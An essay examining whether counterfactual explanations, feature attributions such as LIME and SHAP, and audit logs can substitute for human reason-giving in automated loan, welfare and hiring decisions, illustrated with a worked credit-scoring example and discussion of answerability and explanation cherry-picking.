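# Whether post-hoc explanations and audit logs can substitute for human reason-giving

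## What does a person gain when a decision-maker must give reasons?

Organisations now use software to decide, or help decide, who gets a loan, a welfare benefit or a job. A rejected applicant may receive an explanation that another program generated, or a record of what the system did, instead of a conversation with an official who can say why. Whether either can replace a human who gives reasons depends on what reason-giving does for the recipient.

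Reason-giving means telling the person affected by a decision how the decision-maker justifies it, and standing by that justification. The decision-maker is the organisation that uses the system and is responsible for the result, however much of the work it leaves to software.

Four kinds of output are the main candidates for replacing human reasons. A counterfactual explanation describes how the input would have had to differ for the outcome to change, such as "with an income of €36,000 you would have had the loan". A feature attribution assigns each input feature, such as income or debt, a numerical share of the model's output. A chain-of-thought record is the stored text that a language model wrote as its reasoning before its answer. A decision log, or audit log, is a time-stamped record of inputs, model version, outputs and actions. Counterfactual explanations and feature attributions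 are post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the decision.

Consider a lender that scores applicants with one line of arithmetic, counting money in thousands of euros:

score = 0.5 × income + 2 × years in job − debt

The lender approves anyone who scores 10 or more. Ana gets 15 points for her income of 30 and 4 points for her two years in her job, and loses 12 points for a recorded debt of 12. Her score is 7, so the lender refuses her. But her true debt is 8, because the recorded figure includes a loan of 4 that she repaid and that nobody deleted from her file. With the correct debt, she would score 11 and be approved. Real credit models are far more complicated, but this simple example shows that a wrong decision doesn't require a complex model. The software added the points correctly, but it used the wrong debt figure, so the lender refused someone its own rule should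 have approved.

### What the reasons do

Most obviously, the person learns the grounds for the decision. If the lender tells Ana only that she scored 7 and needed 10, she has nothing to check, but if a loan officer tells her that the lender counted €12,000 of debt, she can see at once that the figure is wrong. The officer's reason has to be specific enough to reveal the error. "Too much debt for your income" would be a true account of the refusal, but Ana, who does have debts, might well accept it without discovering the error.

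A less obvious gain is that giving a reason commits the decision-maker in similar cases. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer described this in a 1995 article, "Giving Reasons", and again in the 2009 book *Thinking Like a Lawyer*. A reason is almost always more general than the decision it supports. A doctor who prescribes a statin because a patient has high cholesterol implies that high cholesterol is a reason to prescribe it to similar patients too, though other considerations may outweigh it. Giving a reason is therefore close to announcing a rule. Schauer imagines telling a friend that he gives to Oxfam because it feeds starving children in Africa. If the friend then asks him to donate to another charity that does the same, he may be able to point to a difference between the charities, or may have run out of money, but he can't treat the request as irrelevant.

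Schauer compares giving a reason to making a promise. Other people reasonably rely on the reason, and it is wrong to invite that reliance and then undercut it. Courts sometimes do so anyway. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the US Supreme Court reasoned that private discrimination becomes the act of the state whenever courts enforce it, but in later cases the Court would not accept all that this reasoning implied. Lawyers call such a decision unprincipled. A court that gives a broad reason also commits itself in cases it cannot yet foresee, which gives courts, and lenders too, a motive to say little. Schauer thinks this helps to explain why the law lets many decision-makers stay silent, and why a careful court may keep its reasons narrow.

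Ana's lender still needs to make such a commitment, even though its formula treats like cases alike and gives anyone with her three recorded figures a 7, because it can replace the formula next month. If a loan officer tells Ana that repaid loans do not count as debt, she and the next applicant with a repaid loan can quote that to the lender even after the software changes. If a program writes the explanation and nobody at the lender has undertaken to honour it, they have much less to rely on, even if the explanation is accurate.

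Legal scholars also hope that giving reasons improves the decision itself. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason‐Giving*, describe the expectation that writing out reasons makes judges deliberate more and keep more strictly to legal norms. This benefit requires the person writing the reasons to be still deciding, so an explanation that a program generates after an automated refusal comes too late to improve that decision.

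Reasons also give the affected person something to ask about. Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) draws on Virginia Eubanks's account of an Indiana pilot programme that automated welfare eligibility. Applicants received denial notices with the phrase "failure to cooperate". State senator Vi Simpson remarked that in the past they could have phoned a caseworker and learned which paper was missing or which line they had forgotten to sign, but "now they don't have anyone to call." The notices gave a reason of sorts, but applicants could no longer ask follow-up questions about it.

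Someone who takes such a call can also admit a mistake. A loan officer who reads the letter confirming Ana's repayment can say that the lender was wrong and run the application again. The officer needs the authority to do this, and an official who may explain a refusal but not change it offers much less.

Finally, a duty to give reasons establishes whose decision it was. In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced IMPACT, a teacher-evaluation model built by the firm Mathematica Policy Research, and used its scores to help decide whom to dismiss. The model was complex and proprietary, and Vredenburgh reports that dismissed teachers could find nobody to explain why they had lost their jobs. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how anyone could justify judging people by a measure they could not explain. It was unclear who ought to reply, because a contractor had built the model but the city had dismissed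 the teachers.

### Answerability

Bax wanted somebody to be what philosophers call answerable. A decision-maker is answerable when it has a duty to respond to questions and objections about a decision, and when others may judge it on the response. Much of the recent work on this idea starts from T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). In that tradition, Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, holds that to be morally responsible for something is to be open, in principle, to demands to justify it. People aren't answerable for their height, so "Why are you so short?" can only be a request for causes. "Why did you refuse me?" can be a request for causes or for a justification, and a reply that gives one may not give the other. Smith also holds that criticizing someone for something they are answerable for includes a demand that they reconsider it.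 For example, telling someone that they fear spiders while believing them harmless is a way of asking them to reconsider both the fear and the belief.

Smith was replying to David Shoemaker, who argued in a 2011 article with the same main title that Scanlon's approach conflates two conceptions of responsibility, attributability and answerability, and neglects accountability altogether. According to a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, Shoemaker takes attributability to concern a person's character, answerability their judgment and accountability their regard for others. Smith replies that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility, and that accountability is answerability where someone has broken an obligation. The dispute matters little for Ana, because both philosophers tie answerability to judgment and she wants to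 question the lender's judgment, whether or not she also has cause to resent the lender.

On Smith's view, people are answerable only for what reflects their judgments about reasons. A scoring formula makes no such judgments, but the lender's staff made several when they chose to count debt against applicants and to trust the credit file. Smith adds that people can be answerable for reasons they never consciously considered or no longer remember, as long as it is fair to expect them to defend those reasons. Smith is writing about individuals, but it seems reasonable to extend the point to a company. If it does extend, the lender can't escape Ana's question by pointing out that no employee looked at her file.

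The legal philosopher Antony Duff developed the idea of answerability for criminal law. In *Answering for Crime* (2007), Duff separates it from liability. *The Reciprocity of Criminal Responsibility* (2024) describes how both apply in a trial, where the defendant must answer the charge and becomes liable to conviction and punishment only if they give no exculpatory answer. Likewise, a lender may owe Ana an answer without owing her a loan. Answerability is also a relation between particular parties. Duff observes that if I miss a drink with a friend, I answer to the friend, and a stranger has no business demanding an explanation.

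In *Responsibility and Reciprocity* (2018), Duff says that whoever calls another person to account must attend seriously to the answer, be ready to be persuaded by it, and be ready to answer in turn. Being ready to be persuaded requires at least some idea of what an adequate answer would be. Duff is writing about the person who demands the answer, but the requirement applies equally well to a lender that hears appeals. If the lender's staff invite Ana to object but have no idea what evidence would lead them to reverse a refusal, they are collecting her objection without being ready to be persuaded by it.

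### Vredenburgh's right to explanation

The argument so far is that a decision-maker ought to accept answerability. Vredenburgh goes further and argues for a right that affected people hold against decision-makers. Following Scanlon, Vredenburgh treats a right as a limit on someone's discretion. On this view, a proposed right must protect a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and impose only a tolerable burden.

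Reasons help a person exercise what Vredenburgh calls "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent one's interests and values to decision-makers and to further them within an institution. This includes having some say over the rules, planning around them, and holding decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. Vredenburgh points out that planning depends on accountability, because it makes little sense to spend years qualifying for something unless one can expect to get errors corrected along the way. In Kafka's *The Trial*, Josef K. never learns the charge against him, so he can neither adjust his conduct nor contest the outcome.

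Vredenburgh limits the right to hierarchical, non-voluntary institutions, including those that distribute goods people cannot reasonably go without. The argument applies to human decisions as well as computer ones, as Kafka's court shows. Jongepier and Keymolen (2022), in *Explanation and Agency*, also argue that people have a moral right to an explanation of choices that significantly affect them and that they do not understand, whether or not a machine was involved. Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, gives the duty a more political basis, arguing that those who hold governing power must exercise it in a way that people can know about and challenge.

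Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to argue that people may need an explanation and not just evidence of a mistake. Behm applied for a series of low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified, but every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade, on a personality test. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and complained to the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Most applicants don't have a father with legal training and would not have understood the significance of a "red" score. They would have needed the employers to explain why they thought the test was relevant to the job.

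The example is persuasive for disputes about whether a criterion is fair, but less so for errors of fact. Ana can see that €12,000 is the wrong number without a theory of credit risk, so a piece of evidence without reasons would be enough for her. She would need the lender's reasons to argue, say, that giving two points for each year in a job is unfair to people on short contracts.

Most resistance to the proposal concerns the difficulty of providing useful explanations. A lay reader may not understand an accurate account of a complicated model, a simple account may be too crude to use, and tailoring one to each person may cost the institution too much. Vredenburgh suggests that institutions disclose their rules in general terms and provide free experts, much like caseworkers, to help people apply them. The example is an Australian government system that calculated welfare debts by spreading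 a person's yearly income evenly across fortnights, which produced false debts for people with seasonal work. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct their own notices without an individual explanation.

Ana could do something similar. With the formula and her true figures, she would get 11 and know that something was wrong, though not yet which of the lender's inputs to dispute. She could not do this calculation with a real credit model, and a simplified version might well be least reliable for people like her, who are close to the pass mark. Vredenburgh accepts that the right rules out some procedures because they are too opaque. An institution may not use a procedure whose rules people have no opportunity to understand when the stakes are high and it is distributing harms or entitlements, but more abstract explanations are enough when it is distributing benefits.

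Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No Right to an Explanation*, reply that a general right of this kind is often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, collect related objections, including that lay people lack the statistical knowledge to use explanations of algorithms, and that critics of algorithms demand transparency that human institutions have never offered. These objections are strong against requiring tailored explanations of complex models, but very weak against telling Ana which debt figure the lender used. Vredenburgh's own caution is more serious for her. An explanation cannot overturn a refusal if there is no appeals process, and an appeals process doesn't help people who can't tell whether they have grounds to appeal.

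### Causes and justifications

Vredenburgh distinguishes between kinds of explanation that are easy to confuse. An agent's motivating reasons are the considerations that the agent took to favour an act and acted on. Causes are a wider class. If Aruna fails to collect a friend from the airport because she is ill, her illness explains the failure but is not a reason on which she acted. Normative reasons are the considerations that actually count in favour of an act, whether or not they motivated the agent. Justifying a decision, in the sense that matters to an affected person, means using normative reasons to show that it is correct.

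The formula and the three recorded figures give a true and complete causal explanation of Ana's refusal, but they do not justify it, because she does not owe €12,000. Someone can also offer a good argument for a decision when that argument played no part in producing it. A plausible account that leaves out or misstates what produced the decision is a rationalisation. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation names what actually produced the output. Human reasons are often unfaithful too. Schauer notes that judicial opinions tend to give legal support for a result rather than report how the judge reached it.

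Huang and Grote use "justification" for a different question, which is whether an organisation can defend using a model at all, considering everyone it will assess. The answer depends partly on the model's track record. A good record cannot settle an individual complaint, because even if the model is right about 95 of every 100 applicants, Ana is claiming to be one of the other five.

### Recourse and contestation

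What Ana should do next depends on whether she thinks the refusal is sound. If she does, she can seek recourse, which means changing her own circumstances to get a better decision next time. If she thinks it is wrong, she can contest it to have someone review or reverse it. On the lender's uncorrected figures, Ana could reach 10 by earning another €6,000 a year or by staying in her job for another eighteen months. Either piece of advice would be accurate, but it would have her work towards a loan she already qualifies for.

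Huang and Grote point out that recourse is cooperative, because the applicant sees no problem with the decision and wants guidance, while contestation is adversarial, because the applicant suspects an error that the organisation may prefer nobody finds. Advice on recourse also has to concern things a person can change, whereas a challenge often depends on things they can't, such as race or age, or on a fault in the record. In their example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its system overestimates her debt-to-income ratio, possibly from outdated data. They conclude that the bank would do better to check her file with her directly than to hope that an explanation exposes the error.

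They also distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn a decision. A letter confirming that Ana repaid the loan should easily be enough to trigger a review. Whether it is enough to overturn the decision depends on the lender's procedures and on whether anyone there is willing to redo the calculation.

### Five tests for a substitute

An output may do one of these jobs well and fail at the rest, so each needs a test of its own. For Ana they come to this:

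- Faithfulness. Does the output name what in fact produced the refusal, including the recorded debt of 12?
- Justification. Does it help to show whether the refusal was correct, as opposed to how it came about?
- Openness to questions. Can she ask where the 12 came from, object to it, and get a reply that takes her objection into account?
- Commitment. Does the lender have to stand by the stated ground in later cases, including after it changes the model?
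- Usefulness in contestation. Can she use the output to obtain a review, and to have the lender replace a score of 7 with the 11 she should have had?

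## What does a counterfactual explanation tell someone who was refused?

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions in Europe. In their example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused her loan because her income was £30,000, and that £45,000 would have been enough. They hoped such statements would help people understand a decision, contest it, and work out what to change before applying again. In Ana's case, though, accurate advice for her next application may do nothing to help her contest this refusal.

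### How the search works

Training a model usually means adjusting its internal weights until its outputs fit known examples. Wachter and colleagues hold the weights fixed and adjust the applicant's data instead, until the output reaches the desired value. Their program looks for the altered record x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's real record, f(x′) is the model's score for the altered record x′, and y′ is the score the applicant needed. The squared term is a penalty for missing that score, and it is zero when f(x′) equals y′. The distance d measures how far the altered record is from the real one. λ sets how much weight the penalty gets relative to the distance. The program finds the best x′ for one value of λ, raises λ, and repeats until the score is close enough to y′.

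The distance needs a common scale, because income in thousands of euros and time in years have no shared unit. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), which measures how widely the feature varies across the data. To get the MAD for income, one takes the median income, works out how far each person's income lies from it, and takes the median of those gaps. If the answer is 10, half of the people earn within €10,000 of the median. The distance is then the sum over all features:

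d(x, x′) = sum of |change in feature| ÷ MAD of that feature

A change therefore counts as small if people in the data commonly differ by that much. Adding up the sizes of the changes, rather than their squares, also tends to produce explanations that change only one or two features, which makes them easier to read.

The choice of distance can completely change the answer. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then asked what would have to differ for each student to get an average prediction. For one white student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, the unscaled squared distance produced an impossible grade average of 8.4, while the MAD-weighted distance left the grade average unchanged and raised the exam score to 34.9.

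### Ana's three counterfactuals

Ana scored 7 and needed 10. She could have gained the missing 3 points from any of her three features. Suppose the MADs among the lender's applicants are 10 for income, 4 for debt and 3 for years in the job. The last column of the table shows what happens if applicants' debts vary more widely, with a MAD of 8.

| Change that brings Ana to 10 | Distance with a debt MAD of 4 | Distance with a debt MAD of 8 |
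|---|---|---|
| €6,000 more income | 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6 | 0.6 |
| €3,000 less debt | 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 | 3 ÷ 8 = 0.375 |
| 1.5 more years in her job | 1.5 ÷ 3 = 0.5 | 0.5 |

With a debt MAD of 4, the nearest approval is the one where Ana has more time in her job, at a distance of 0.5. Combining features doesn't get any closer, because making up half the missing points through time in her job and half through income would give a distance of 0.25 + 0.3 = 0.55. The search approaches its answer gradually as λ rises. At a λ of 0.1, the best compromise is about 13 extra months, which gives a score of 9.17. The score is 9.92 at a λ of 1 and 9.99 at a λ of 10, so the program ends up reporting 18 extra months.

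With a debt MAD of 8, the same program would report debt, although only the spread of other people's debts has changed, not Ana's record, the formula or the pass mark. The difference matters to her because the debt statement is the only one of the three that could lead her to the false record. If she hears that eighteen more months in her job would have been enough, she has no reason to think about the loan she repaid.

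Even the debt statement can mislead if it gives only the difference. Ana knows that she owes €8,000, so if the lender tells her "You would have had the loan with €3,000 less debt", she may conclude that she needs to owe €5,000. The format that Wachter and colleagues define avoids this by giving both the recorded value and the value needed. If the lender says that it counted €12,000 and would have accepted €9,000, Ana can see that she already qualifies.

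Wachter and colleagues had errors like this in mind. They point out that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people correct inaccurate data but doesn't require an organisation to say which records influenced a decision, so someone looking for an error might have to check tens of thousands of items. A counterfactual narrows the search, though for Ana it may point to the wrong record. That is one reason to give people several counterfactuals, as Wachter and colleagues also suggest. Ana's lender could easily give her all three, but if a model used hundreds of features, somebody would have to decide which counterfactuals to include.

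### Strengths of the method

All three statements about Ana are true of the formula, and anyone who can run it can check them. With 3.5 years in her job, she would get 15 + 7 − 12 = 10. If the lender made up a counterfactual, rerunning the formula once would expose it. Nobody can run a comparable test on a loan officer's remark that the lender was "worried about her debts".

The method is also easy to apply. Wachter and colleagues used the same standard optimisation software that trains neural networks. Other search programs just feed altered records to the model until the outcome changes, so they don't need access to its internals. A company can therefore explain a decision without publishing the model.

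Counterfactuals are also easy to understand. The network that predicted law students' grades was tiny by modern standards, but no layperson could have learned much from a list of its 941 weights, whereas each counterfactual fitted into a sentence. Huang and Grote cite psychological research suggesting that children learn to reason about how the past could have gone differently between the ages of five and twelve. These advantages help explain why counterfactuals became the usual way to advise rejected applicants, and the EU's Court of Justice has since looked favourably on such explanations.

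However, a rerun only confirms that a statement is true. The statement about Ana's time in her job leaves out the feature that lowered her score by 12 points, and it gives no argument that the lender is right to reward long service. Counterfactual explanations are therefore fairly faithful, though they give only a small part of the truth, and they offer almost no justification.

### Acting on the advice

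In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) identify four assumptions behind explanations that highlight a few features. The first is that changing a feature corresponds to something a person can do. The second is that the spread of the data provides a fair common scale for comparing different features. The third is that the advice can ignore the rest of the person's life. The fourth is that the model is stable, responds consistently to improvement and has only two possible outcomes. Each of these assumptions can fail for an ordinary borrower.

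Suppose the lender tells Ana that €6,000 more income would have been enough, and she finds a new job that pays that much more. Her years in the job fall to zero, so her new score is 18 + 0 − 12 = 6, which is lower than before. If she had stayed in her old job for another year and received a €2,000 raise, she would have scored 16 + 6 − 12 = 10. The lender's statement was accurate only if everything else stayed the same, and she had no way of knowing that her years in the job were among the things that had to stay the same.

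*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) shows how the same problem can make advice too demanding. In its example, an applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank. The model approves a loan when salary plus five times the bank balance reaches $225,000, and the applicant's total is $200,000. If only one of these changes, the applicant needs a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if people in this position save 30% of their salary, a raise to $85,000 would also add $3,000 to the balance, bringing the total to $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000. A raise of $10,000 would then be enough, rather than the $25,000 given in the counterfactual.

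They propose searching for the set of actions that takes the least effort instead of the nearest altered record, using a causal model to predict how each action affects the other features. They also prove that making the changes in a counterfactual is generally guaranteed to work only if the changed features don't affect any others. But a sufficiently accurate causal model is hard to get. Wachter and colleagues had already argued that building one and explaining it to laypeople would be extremely hard, and that treating features as independent is reasonable when the aim is to find mistakes in the data. Using the two approaches for different purposes seems right to me, but only where the aim is clear. Causal links between features are a strong objection to using counterfactuals as advice, but a weak one to using them to find errors, because correcting the debt figure in Ana's record has no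 effect on her income or her years in the job.

The scale is also a problem for advice. Barocas and colleagues imagine one lender whose data make $5,000 of income equivalent to a year in a job, and a competitor whose data make it $10,000. The two could give the same applicant different advice, and neither figure reflects how much effort a raise or another year in the job would take that person. A lender also can't see the applicant's other plans. Someone about to change jobs for better health insurance would be foolish to stay because of a lender's automated advice.

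The model may not behave as the counterfactual's advice implies. Barocas and colleagues describe a possible model that favours people with two to four years in their job over people with five or more, so an applicant who waits too long loses the advantage. An applicant may also want a loan only at a low interest rate, while the counterfactual describes how to get one at a high rate. The lender chooses which outcome to explain, and it could choose the one that earns it the most.

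Lenders also retrain their models, so the formula may change during the eighteen months Ana is relying on it. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, point out that the advice can itself cause the change. If many rejected applicants follow it, the data shift, and the refitted model may no longer approve people who did as the lender suggested. Wachter and colleagues suggest that organisations could agree by contract to honour a counterfactual for a set period. Such a contract would meet the test of commitment, but the commitment would come from the lender, because the search program only predicts how the current model would decide.

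### Who chooses the statement

Ana has three simple counterfactuals and an unlimited number of mixed ones, such as €2,000 more income together with one more year in her job. Huang and Grote call this the Rashomon problem, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event, although here all the accounts are true. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) separates counterfactuals that give necessary reasons from those that give sufficient ones, and finds that nearly all existing programs produce a single type, a kind of sufficient reason for an individual case. For Ana, eighteen more months would be sufficient for approval but not necessary, because correcting one record would also be enough.

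Whoever chooses which true statements to give has considerable power. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's *Explanation Hacking* (2024) argues that offering people feasible advice invites abuse of this power, and that explanations should aim at understanding instead. Huang and Grote describe explanation hacking as a decision-maker's selection of counterfactuals that serve its own interests. For example, a lender that doesn't want customers to examine its credit files could tell Ana about her years in the job and never mention debt.

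Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, show how hard this can be to prove. They define an explanation as cherry-picked if it is not the one ranked first under the provider's real selection rule. In one of their examples, a model refuses a loan to a 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000 in a temporary job. She would have been approved with two changes, as a man earning €28,000. She would also have been approved with three changes, if she had earned €26,000, had a permanent job and been a year older. If the provider's rule is to make the fewest changes, it should give her the explanation that mentions gender. A provider that wants to hide the role of gender can give her the other explanation and afterwards announce a different rule, the smallest total distance on a rescaled measure. The explanation without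 gender then ranks first, with a distance of 1.025 against 1.044. Either rule is respectable, but choosing between them after seeing the results is deceptive.

Hinns and colleagues then tested whether an auditor could catch a provider that secretly avoided mentioning sex, relationship or marital status in its explanations. The auditor had the code and the stated rule, which was again to make the fewest changes. There were no discrepancies in the first ten cases and eight in the first hundred. A more finely graded rule made the cheating easier to detect because fewer explanations tied for best.

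Many programs find counterfactuals by a partly random search, which makes an auditor's job harder still. In 25 of 100 paired comparisons, the search that avoided sensitive features produced explanations with fewer changes on average than the other search. An auditor who doesn't know the random settings therefore can't treat a slightly worse explanation as a sign of cheating, or a better one as a sign of honesty. Hinns and colleagues conclude that fixing a standard, reproducible procedure in advance is better than trying to detect manipulation later. Barocas and colleagues similarly want lenders, at a minimum, to disclose how they generate explanations.

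A fixed procedure would stop the lender from choosing a statement to suit itself, but it wouldn't necessarily help Ana. If the debt MAD is 4, an honest lender that follows the published method will still tell her about her years in the job.

### Three kinds of wrong decision

When there are too many counterfactuals, the usual remedy is to keep those a person can act on. Programs that give advice therefore leave out changes to race, sex or age. Huang and Grote observe that these are often the features a person needs to see to contest a decision. The statements most useful for recourse therefore hardly overlap with those most useful for contestation, and no single statement can be relied on to serve both purposes.

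The right counterfactual is most powerful against a wrong decision when that decision was discriminatory. In the experiment with law students, the counterfactuals for both black students in a sample of five changed their race to white, which showed that the model's predictions for them depended on race. Huang and Grote imagine an applicant called Kenji, who would have been hired with one more year of experience and would also have been hired if he were white. They argue that Kenji should be able to use the statement about race to demand a review, even if the extra year is the smaller change. They also think this shows a weakness in the proposal to aim at understanding. If race was not the main reason for the rejection, an explanation of the main reason would leave it out, but Kenji would still have grounds to object.

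Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that doesn't mention race is not evidence that race was irrelevant. In their sample, the white students' counterfactuals never mentioned race, although they came from the same model as counterfactuals that did. A model can also discriminate through a stand-in such as a postcode. Features can also matter only in combination. For example, a woman who isn't white might still have been rejected if only her race or only her sex were different, but interviewed if she were a white man. Ruling out discrimination completely requires testing every combination of changes, and ten yes-or-no characteristics have 1,023 of them. Wachter and colleagues accept that large-scale statistical analysis is probably a better way to find systematic bias.

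A counterfactual is sometimes only the first step in an argument against a refusal. Employers rejected Kyle Behm after a personality test. To challenge them, he would have needed to know that a better result would have got him an interview, and then to show that his bipolar disorder explained the low score and had no bearing on the job. Another applicant with the same score and counterfactual might have no grounds for a challenge.

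A model can also be accurate in general and wrong about a particular person. Huang and Grote's example is Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model places at high risk of chronic fatigue. According to the counterfactual, he would not be at high risk if he ate meat or dairy. The pattern is sensible because vegan diets often contain less iron and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron, so the pattern doesn't apply to him. The counterfactual gives him something specific to dispute if he knows enough about diet, anaemia and his own condition to see the mistake. To choose that counterfactual for him in advance, the hospital would have to know where its model goes wrong, in which case it would presumably have tried to fix the model.

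Errors in the data or the calculation take the least expertise to recognise, but counterfactuals are an unreliable way to find them. Aisha, the mortgage applicant whose bank overestimated her debt-to-income ratio, would notice the error at once if the bank told her what ratio it required, because she could work out that hers was already lower. But such errors can occur in any field in the data, and a search for the smallest change treats every recorded figure as correct, so it does not favour the false one. Aisha could change her debt, so a program that gives practical advice might well mention it, but only if reducing it happened to be the smallest change that would get her approved.

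Huang and Grote suggest letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals with a caseworker's help. For a data error, their simpler remedy of confirming the file with the applicant is hard to improve on. Even the ideal counterfactual would show Ana only that the lender counted €12,000, not which loans made up the total or who had reported them. She would need to get those details from the lender's records or staff before she could have the figure corrected.

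## What do feature attributions show, and who controls them?

A counterfactual explanation may omit the debt that Ana's lender got wrong. A feature attribution lists every recorded figure with a score, so it includes the false one. The size of that figure's score, and what Ana can conclude from it, depend on the method and on settings the lender chooses. The two best-known methods are LIME and SHAP.

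### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". Their idea was that a model can be too complicated to describe as a whole and still behave simply around a single case. To explain a decision about one applicant, a program does the following:

1. It makes many copies of the applicant's record and changes the figures at random.
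2. It runs the model on each copy.
3. It gives each copy a weight of exp(−D² ÷ σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the real record, so that close copies count most.
4. It fits a short linear formula to the results, by minimising the weighted sum of (model's output − formula's output)².

The coefficients of the short formula are the explanation. If the lender ran LIME on Ana's score, it would get 0.5 points per thousand euros of income, 2 per year in the job and −1 per thousand euros of debt, because its model is already a linear formula. These coefficients would be correct, but they would be the same for every other applicant.

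The setting σ controls how far the neighbourhood extends, and it can greatly change the explanation. Suppose the lender runs LIME on the yes-or-no decision instead of the score. With a very small σ, almost all the copies that carry significant weight are refusals like Ana's, so the coefficients are close to zero and no feature seems to matter. A larger σ brings in some approved copies, and the coefficients move away from zero. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge a related limit: if the model is highly irregular even close to the applicant, there may be no linear formula that describes it faithfully. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits and reporting the result to the user.

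LIME can help people find faults in their own models. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a program that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME revealed, as the accuracy figure did not, that the program was relying on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

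### Shapley values

SHAP uses a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a team's earnings among its members. Each member gets the amount the earnings rise when that person joins, averaged over every order in which the team could assemble. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) treats the features as the team and the model's output as the earnings.

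Most models can't run with a figure missing, so a feature that hasn't yet joined takes its value from a reference, such as the average applicant. To explain Ana's score, the program starts from the average applicant's record and replaces the figures with Ana's one at a time, noting how far the score moves at each step. It then averages over all the possible orders. For feature i, the result is

φᵢ = sum over S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

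S is any set of features that leaves out i, |S| is the number of features in it, and n is the total number of features. v(S) is the score when the features in S have Ana's values and the rest have the reference values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Suppose the average applicant earns €40,000, owes €10,000 and has been in their job for five years, which gives a score of 20. Replacing the average income with Ana's changes the score by 0.5 × (30 − 40) = −5. Her debt contributes −(12 − 10) = −2, and her years in the job contribute 2 × (2 − 5) = −6. Together these changes lower the score from 20 to Ana's 7. The order of the replacements makes no difference because the formula only adds the features' separate effects. Lundberg and Lee show that for linear models with independent features, each contribution is the feature's weight times its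 difference from the average.

The order does matter when features interact. Imagine that the lender takes another 6 points from anyone who earns under €35,000 and has been in their job for less than three years. Ana's score falls to 1. The penalty applies only once the program has replaced both her income and her years in the job. Each of the two is replaced second in half of the orders, so each gets half of the penalty, and the contributions become −8 for income, −2 for debt and −9 for years. This is a fair way to split the 6 points, but Ana can't tell from it that one more year in her job would remove the whole penalty.

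Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only contributions of this additive kind that meet three conditions: they add up to the model's output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's contribution never shrinks when a change to the model makes that feature matter more. The proof gives SHAP a stronger theoretical basis than LIME, whose settings are largely a matter of judgment, but it doesn't determine which reference to use.

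### Ana's main reason changes

Suppose the lender returns to its original formula, without the extra penalty. An analyst then proposes comparing Ana with applicants under 30 instead of all applicants. On average, applicants under 30 have an income of 32, a debt of 6 and three years in their jobs, which gives a score of 16.

| Feature | Ana's recorded figure | Contribution against all applicants (score 20) | Contribution against applicants under 30 (score 16) |
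|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | −5 | −1 |
| Debt | 12 | −2 | −6 |
| Years in job | 2 | −6 | −2 |
| Total | | −13 | −9 |

Both columns are correct, and the formula, Ana's record and the decision are the same in each, but the main reason for the refusal changes from her short time in her job to her debt. A lender may report only the largest contributions, for instance to meet the US requirement to give rejected applicants the principal reasons. If it does, its choice of reference determines whether it tells Ana that her debt counted against her.

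The comparison with all applicants also makes the error look trivial. Debt has the smallest contribution, −2, so Ana would probably ignore it. With her true debt of 8, the contribution would be +2, and that increase of 4 points would have got her the loan.

Fuller disclosure would help Ana a lot. Suppose the lender shared her recorded figures, the reference figures and the contributions, and told her that the model was linear. She could divide −6 by the three-year gap to find that each year is worth 2 points, and find in the same way that each €1,000 of debt lowers her score by 1 point. She could then recalculate her score with the correct debt. But this works only because she knows that the model is linear.

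### Complex models

Without that knowledge, an applicant can draw the wrong conclusion from an attribution. A model might give 4 points for two years in a job, 2 points for three years and 10 points for five. Ana, who has two years, still gets −6 for her time in the job when compared with an average applicant who has five. She might reasonably conclude that she should stay another year, but that would lower her score by 2 points.

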